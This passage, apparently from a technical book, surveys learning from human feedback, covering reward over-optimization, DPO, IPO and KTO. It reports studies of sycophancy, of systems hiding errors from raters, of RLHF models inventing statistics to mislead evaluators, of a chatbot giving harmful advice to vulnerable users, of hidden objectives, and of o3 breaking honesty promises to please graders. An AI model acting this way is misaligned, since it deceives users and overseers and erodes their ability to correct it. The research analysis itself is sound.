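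OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several factors that might affect it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters rewarded hedging because of this instruction, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

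The best-studied fault of this kind is sycophancy, seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologized and changed the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a chatbot's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

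Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to see whether human feedback encourages models to agree with users. They had GPT-4 describe the answers in terms of 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a formula that predicted the raters' choices from these features. The formula was right 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

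The researchers then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to select the best of many candidate answers. Stronger selection increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. But when they began the conversation with a request for truthfulness, the same reward model selected more truthful answers. The network evidently contained information about truthfulness that had too little effect on its ordinary scores.

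*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid, and finds that raters don't simply reward flattery. The answers they preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to agree also varied with the subject and with how the designers had collected the comparisons. These results fit Sharma and colleagues' modest effect sizes. A modest bias can still matter a great deal, however, because training searches for the answers that score highest rather than sampling answers at the rate that raters approve of them.

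### Over-optimization

To test what happens when this search goes too far, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker drift penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the reward model's predictions continued to rise. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with lower human approval. One of the over-optimized policies used the same formula for nearly every post. Its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", said this was "negatively effecting" the lease, and ended with "pls halp". No rater would have chosen this over a normal summary, but the comparisons used to train the reward model had included nothing like it.

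This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human raters would have required an enormous number of judgments, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. At any point, they could check a policy's score from the gold model, which they treated as the true score.

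Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.3. The true reward is 2.6 at d = 5 and peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10.3. It has fallen to 2.0 by d = 20 and is back to zero near d = 28, where all that training has left the policy no better than when it started. The smaller reward model's own score gives no warning, because it continues to rise.

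In these experiments, the value of a stayed about the same for reward models of every size, while b fell as they grew. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 would raise the peak from 3.1 to 5.0 and move it to d = 20. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

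Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing answers with high scores then selects for noise as much as for true reward, so the true reward would rise half as much as the score and never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause. The fridge summary suggests one possible cause, that the reward model's errors get larger as the policy moves away from anything the raters compared.

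In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty made training stop earlier on the curve, but a policy at a given distance from the starting model had about the same true reward with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Designers can also ask raters to compare the drifted policy's answers and retrain the reward model on their verdicts. The summarization and InstructGPT procedures both allow for repeating this cycle, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

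These results measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its comparisons, which here was a gold model that was right by definition. Human raters make mistakes, so a policy that learns to sound confident or to agree with the user could score highly with the reward model and also win the raters' approval. A graph of human approval would then show no decline. Fresh comparisons would correct the fridge summaries, but they would only confirm an error that raters don't notice.

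### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may miss an error because the system's behavior hides it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes simple cases in which a system carries out tasks in a computer terminal and the rater sees only a log of the output. The system can add a short instruction to a command to discard any error messages.

Suppose that installing a program is worth 1 to the rater, leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and a failed attempt is worth −1 because it leaves a mess. Half of all attempts fail. If the system reports errors, its average rating is 0. If it discards them, a failure leaves the log empty. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure and a 90% chance that the system did nothing, so she rates it −0.1. The average rating rises to 0.45, though the system fails as often as before. Training will therefore favor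 discarding the errors. If she were certain that an empty log meant a failure, discarding errors would not raise the average rating.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls overjustification. Suppose a successful command normally leaves the log empty, but the system can produce a detailed log instead, which wastes the rater's time and lowers the value of a success to her from 1 to 0.8. If she gives an empty log only a 30% chance of meaning success, she will rate a quiet success 0.3 and a documented one 0.8. Training will favor the documented one, although the quiet one is worth more to her.

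In both cases the policy would go wrong even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what raters believe about the system's behavior, so that designers can use those beliefs to interpret the ratings. In the first example, designers who knew about the rater's 10% could divide −0.1 by 0.1 and work out that a failure is worth −1 to her. They could then apply that value whenever the system's records showed a failure, whether or not she had seen it.

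This remedy adds a second human model, which can also be wrong. Designers who believed that the rater suspected a failure half the time would divide by 0.5, conclude that she values a failure at only −0.2, and train a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding failures. They can't determine from the ratings alone which figure is right, since a mild dislike of failure and a strong suspicion produce the same −0.1 as a strong dislike and a mild suspicion. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty separating a demonstrator's goals from her planning.

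### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

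OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. Its training combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

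If the account is right, the update changed whose approval the model was trained to win. InstructGPT's raters were paid to judge answers to other people's requests and had detailed instructions, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up has no instructions and is judging an answer about her own ideas, often within seconds. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

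The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and the results, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, suggested that they liked it. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, like Kumar and Garrabrant's student who prepares from past exam papers. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to letting such doubts block a release even when trial users are happy.

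## Direct preference optimization: training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on raters' comparisons without first training a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged RLHF's two stages into one by rewriting the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy itself. The learned model of human judgment is no longer a separate network, but DPO keeps the explicit model, the Bradley–Terry formula.

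### Deriving the loss

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the drift penalty, whose weight is λ. If a policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/λ in place of β, and with each answer weighted by how often the starting model gives it. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. The best policy gives A 73% of the time at λ = 0.1, but only 52% of the time at λ = 1.

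Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ ln( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + λ ln Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Nobody can compute it. But Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given request, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels:

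P(A over B) = σ( λ ln( π*(A) / π₀(A) ) − λ ln( π*(B) / π₀(B) ) ).

The reward no longer appears in the formula. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, using the same logarithmic loss that would otherwise fit a reward model.

If λ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the answer a rater preferred and halved that of the one she rejected, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) = 0.14, so the policy implies a 53.5% chance that she would prefer the first answer. To imply 75%, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If both answers have 100 tokens, this only requires each token of the preferred answer to become about 6% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely.

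The policy now writes answers and also provides an implicit reward for any answer, through the ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's. DPO still depends on raters, because it is fitted to their comparisons. It also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions, so raters who disagree, or a rater who is swayed by confidence, cause much the same problems as with a separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

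### When the raters all agree

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, also drop the Bradley–Terry model. They object that if everyone prefers A to B, the model can match this only with an infinite gap in reward. The best policy then never gives B, however large the drift penalty's weight λ is.

People seldom all prefer the same response, but a small sample of raters will often agree. If 80% of people prefer response A, three raters will all pick it about half the time. In language model training, most pairs are judged only once, so the data can't show any disagreement about them.

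Standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to underfitting in its reward models. In practice, a reward model scores A somewhat higher than B rather than infinitely higher, so the drift penalty can still restrain a policy trained on those scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), assumes no score behind the raters' choices. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one drawn from a fixed source, minus the drift penalty. In practice, training minimizes

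( ln( π(winner) / π₀(winner) ) − ln( π(loser) / π₀(loser) ) − 1/(2λ) )².

At λ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so even a unanimous verdict raises the winner's odds over the loser by a factor of only e⁵, or about 148. The table gives the factor for other levels of agreement when the two answers are the only ones available.

| Raters who prefer A | Growth in the odds of A over B under DPO, λ = 0.1 | The same under IPO, λ = 0.1 |
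|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | About a million times | 20 times |
| 100% | No limit | 148 times |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because λ weighs drift against reward in one and against the chance of winning in the other. The important point is that the values in the DPO column have no upper limit.

IPO still combines raters' preferences by a vote. When the fixed source gives every answer equally often, IPO favors answers with a high Borda count, as the Bradley–Terry model does. It would therefore still favor answer B in the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the method only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In one of these, three comparisons put the answers in a consistent order, and DPO learned to always give the top answer at every penalty weight they tried. IPO stayed closer to its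 starting point when the penalty was strong.

### Labels of good and bad

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry model with another explicit model of human judgment. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, are less sensitive to changes further from that point, and feel losses more strongly than gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size.

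KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let s be the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the starting model does, and let z be the reference point, which is the policy's average drift (its KL divergence from the starting model). Training maximizes

σ( k (s − z) ) for a good answer and σ( k (z − s) ) for a bad one,

where k sets how quickly the value levels off. Suppose a good answer has become 20 times as likely, so that s is 3, and k is 0.1. Its value is 0.57 if z is 0. If z is also 3, the value is 0.50, the same as before training. So the policy gains nothing by making good answers likelier through indiscriminate drift, and has to learn what distinguishes them.

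Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, in comparisons judged mostly by GPT-4. On a test of school mathematics, a model trained with KTO answered 53.5% of questions correctly, against 40.0% for one trained with DPO from the same starting point. The KTO model still reached 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

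KTO's results are weak evidence that prospect theory describes raters better than the Bradley–Terry model does. The researchers replaced Kahneman and Tversky's curve with the logistic function because the original made training unstable. By default they also weight good and bad answers equally, which leaves out loss aversion, and they generally recommend weighting the good ones at least as heavily as the bad. The shape of the curve does matter, since replacing it with a straight line cut the score on one set of reasoning problems from 52.6% to 6.1%. But this may be because of its effect on training rather than because it describes raters accurately. The curve is flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard for the policy to fit. Ignoring them helps when they are mislabeled, but some may be examples the policy needs to learn from.

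Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that KTO has an advantage when raters contradict each other. DPO's best policy can produce the minority's preferred answer more often than the majority's, whereas a KTO update always raises the odds of the majority's preferred answer if good and bad answers have equal weight. The contrast seems weaker than it sounds. At λ = 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, DPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 58, so B stays ahead only if the starting model produced it more than 58 times as often as A. Even then, DPO makes A more likely relative to B, but the drift penalty keeps the change too small to put A ahead.

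KTO is attractive in practice because good-or-bad labels are cheap and plentiful. But in these experiments, most of the labels came from existing comparisons. The preferred answer in each pair was labeled good and the other bad, even if both were good. A company could instead use its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI suspects that this kind of signal made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

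### What the reward model was contributing

DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to an eighth of its original value, the implied preference is 53.5%, the same as when the preferred answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's halves. In the first case, the lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be ones no rater has seen.

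*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF.) A starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and the only verdict on record is that A is better than B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes it. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its drift penalty applies to the answers the policy itself writes, and the penalty for giving C would be infinite.

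Their experiments, now mainly of historical interest, favored RLHF. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred RLHF's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. RLHF needed careful tuning to do this well. With ordinary settings, PPO cut a model's success on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, while larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. Poor tuning may explain why some earlier comparisons favored DPO. The most striking gap was on competitive programming, where PPO solved 22.4% of problems and DPO none. But PPO's reward there came from running the programs on test cases, so this result is not evidence about the value of a model of human raters.

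Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model can't contain more information about raters than their comparisons do, and the researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, training with or without one leads to the same policy. They then trained models to summarize Reddit posts both ways, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. One policy learned directly from the human comparisons by DPO. For the other, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, used it to rank 25 of the policy's own summaries of each post, and trained the policy by DPO to prefer the top-ranked summary to the bottom-ranked one.

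Training with the reward model raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by a fairly steady 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data. It even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of posts used to train the policy added almost nothing, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from training on more posts.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn the simpler skill from the limited human data, and reinforcement learning can then search for summaries that score well. If so, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than writing, and they tested two such tasks. When the summaries were only two words long, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. It vanished when the score was the number of words a summary shared,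 in order, with a particular human-written summary, because anyone who knew that summary well enough to judge by it could also write it out.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute a common version of this explanation, that DPO's implicit reward suffers because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, even though the policy behind the implicit model couldn't produce a single correct route.

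Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two kinds of reward model handle wording. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of specific tokens, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase. In tests with six language models, the separate reward models usually did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This account could also explain one of Swamy and colleagues' results, since sensitivity to exact words does no harm when the score counts exact words, but it less obviously explains the result with two-word summaries.

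This weakness matters most when a policy has to learn from its own new answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) again finds that a separately trained preference model classifies newly generated answers more accurately than the one implicit in a DPO policy. Iterative versions of DPO often use a separate preference model to label new answers, so they again depend on a learned model of human judgment.

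A separate reward model isn't always an advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data when one of the networks is too limited for its job. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best behavior, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO does at least as well, because it avoids learning from an inaccurate model of the raters. The second case is plausible, since the largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion.

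With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which raters care about only k of d features of an answer. After n comparisons, a reward model trained to rely on only a few features can reach an error of roughly k ln d / n, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is 69 / n against 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because it has to learn the preferences through the policy's probabilities, which don't preserve their simple structure.

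## Models of the rater that form inside a trained system

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but any policy trained on people's judgments may still form a model of those people, and no designer chose what that model contains.

One argument that training encourages a system to model its rater is that training makes answers more likely when they win approval, and approval depends on what the rater believes, notices and likes. Suppose a rater can check 90% of answers. On the other 10%, she approves whatever matches her own opinion, which is wrong half the time. A policy that always answers correctly wins her approval 95% of the time, while one that predicts her verdict wins it every time, by giving the wrong answer wherever she is mistaken and can't check. Training would therefore favor the policy that models the rater over the one that is always correct.

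This doesn't establish how a policy will earn those points. Habits such as writing longer or more confident answers also raise approval, and a network can acquire them without representing anybody. The evidence is easier to judge if we keep three things apart:

- A network represents the user if its internal activity carries information about the person in the conversation, such as her age or her opinions.
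- It represents the grader if its activity carries information about whatever scores the answer, which may be a paid rater, a reward model or a program that runs tests.
- It uses a representation if changing the representation would change the answer.

A chatbot might represent its user in detail and use that representation only to explain things at the right level. The user can also be the grader, as when a company trains the chatbot on its customers' thumbs-up ratings.

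### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a network learns to predict their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose footage scores best. Some of those actions might rig the camera to show a diamond that is no longer there.

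To predict that footage, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. The designers could therefore add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions about the vault. They would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and states it. A human simulator works out from the predicted footage what a person watching it would believe. If asked whether the diamond is still in the room, they would answer as follows.

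| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief rigs the camera undetectably, then takes it | No | Yes |

The training data can't include correct labels for the last case, because the people who write the labels would get it wrong.

If those people also make mistakes in the easier cases, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. If they make none, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier for training to find. The translator may be easier to find because it only has to look up something the predictor has already computed, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people interpret footage. However, the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's representation of the world diverges from ours, whereas the simulator's complexity depends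 only on how people think. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, picking out the diamond might take more computation than imitating a viewer. A language model has probably already learned much of what imitation requires, because its pretraining consists of predicting what people write.

Christiano and colleagues consider several possible remedies and look for a case that defeats each one. In one, a person would operate the vault, try to fool other viewers, and then label the footage. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, because the operator might exploit a software flaw that viewers don't think of. It would not expose a reporter that simulates a person who checks for every flaw people could think of, and that reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the predictor might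 learn from its data faster than people and their assistants can.

Other remedies penalize the reporter for how it reaches its answers. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to infer what happened from the footage each time, so a penalty on computation might favor the translator. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, although they describe cases in which imitating a person still takes less computation. Designers could also compare answers across situations. If two break-ins are almost identical and the reporter mentions only the one that shows on camera, it is probably simulating a viewer.

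The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honorable mention to a related idea, which uses pairs of situations that look the same on camera, although the diamond is missing from one. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. That reward alone wouldn't ensure that the difference had anything to do with the diamond.

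It is unclear how worried to be about this. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that works in every case at perhaps 50%. The center's later article, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still aims to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the problem to chatbots: if the trainers' list of correct answers contains no mistakes, training on it does not favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true.

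### Raters who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one language model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choices, and another to write programs.

For the questions, the reward came from a model of human judgment, either a specialized one fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments or a general one fitted to the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

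| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct barely more often than before training. The trained model invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict those tests. But a program fitted to two simple tests tends to pass other simple tests too, so the model could have succeeded without predicting them. Comparing approval before and after training measures the effect of training, but doesn't show whether the network contains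 a model of any evaluator.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report a more basic problem. The training code cut the passages so short that, in GPT-4o's judgment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Neither the model being trained nor its reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except answers that sounded right.

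They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both networks the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of language model seems to have mattered as well. They didn't rerun the human evaluation or either of the other two experiments. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

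Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about RLHF as companies practice it, but better evidence about training in which the reward can't track the truth. That resembles the situation in the vault, except that the cause here was the cut passages rather than questions beyond human judgment.

### Adapting to the user

Users reveal much more about themselves to a chatbot than paid raters do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on good-or-bad ratings from simulated users, through repeated rounds of KTO. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. A few rated the chatbot highly for encouraging it. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving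 everyone else appropriate advice.

An example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, and sensible advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice averages 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement averages −0.96. A policy that gives each group the response it rewards averages 1. Only a policy that responds to who the user is can gain that 0.04 over sensible advice for everyone, and it loses no reward from the majority by doing so.

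The conversations began with background about the user, which for the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers showed that changing only this background could change the advice from sensible to harmful. They report that the targeting also appeared when the background didn't mention gullibility. Varying a single fact about the user gives good evidence that the policy uses that fact. It doesn't show how much the policy represents about the user, since a learned link between certain phrases and encouragement would have the same effect.

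Ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on those tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one setting, the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The filtering stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

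Language models simulated all of these users, and the researchers designed the feedback. The experiments show that training can find susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real users are susceptible. The results also apply less to paid raters. A policy normally has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a representation of the user inside the network. *How High Is 0.6?* revisits this experiment, so the accuracy of their classifiers is poor evidence, but their interventions are more informative. For each of four user attributes, they found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B and pushed the activity one way or the other along it while the model answered 30 questions.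 GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair went with, for example, the richer user. It was right for 93% to 100% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, a chatbot suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but said there weren't any after the researchers pushed its activity towards low socioeconomic status.

The probes (classifiers trained on a network's internal activity) that best identified an attribute were not the best for changing it. One set identified attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy, but pushing the activity along the directions those probes found worked for only 80% to 93% of questions. Another set was better for steering but slightly less accurate at identifying attributes. A probe can therefore find information that is present in the network without finding the form in which the network uses it.

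Interventions also have limits. A strong one may put the network into a state that no real conversation would produce, and in Holmov and colleagues' experiment, editing one attribute also changed many answers about others. Chen and colleagues' results also don't connect the user's attributes with approval. Telling poorer users that direct flights don't exist reflects a stereotype, and there is no sign that it would please a rater.

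### Beliefs about the grader

Researchers can plant beliefs about a grader in a model to study what the model does with them. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, including that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs, and other researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) later recovered some of the beliefs from how fine-tuning had changed the model's scores for individual tokens. "Chocolate" stood out, as did "AI", the beliefs' common theme.

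Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that models trained in this way then act as the planted beliefs imply. So a model can use what it believes about a grader. But the researchers supplied both the beliefs and the training, so it remains unclear whether ordinary training makes a model depend on what its grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment to find out. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some behavior f while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two are the other way round. The measure is

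gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards it) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to put the two in conflict, or a model may assume they agree. In an early version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style.

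The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Measured in log-odds, which allow for different starting rates, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

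Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference to the late version, which had broken its promise nearly as often before it received any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred that it finish the task.

A reply on LessWrong, *comment on measuring reward seeking by instilling*, suggests that the test may exaggerate how far models side with graders. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has had safety training, already leans towards the grader. A version the researchers had trained to please users still showed almost no preference for users over the grader on three of four broader coding tests. Such exaggeration would not easily explain the growth during o3's training, because on coding style the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed roughly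 flat while those involving the grader tended to rise.

Swapping a model's beliefs shows that it uses them, but not what it represents when no beliefs have been planted. Its written reasoning gives some indication. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which covers the same training run, reports how often the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test when it was in one. That share rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs, although its training had included none of these tests. In a scenario about falsifying logs, later training cut reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

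Probes could help here, since they read a model's internal activity rather than what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, though at least 93.9% of the models' outputs gave no sign of awareness. Pushing the internal activity along the probe's direction made the models mention being tested more often. But the test prompts came from collections such as school mathematics problems, while the ordinary ones came from real chats, so the probes may partly have detected subject or style.

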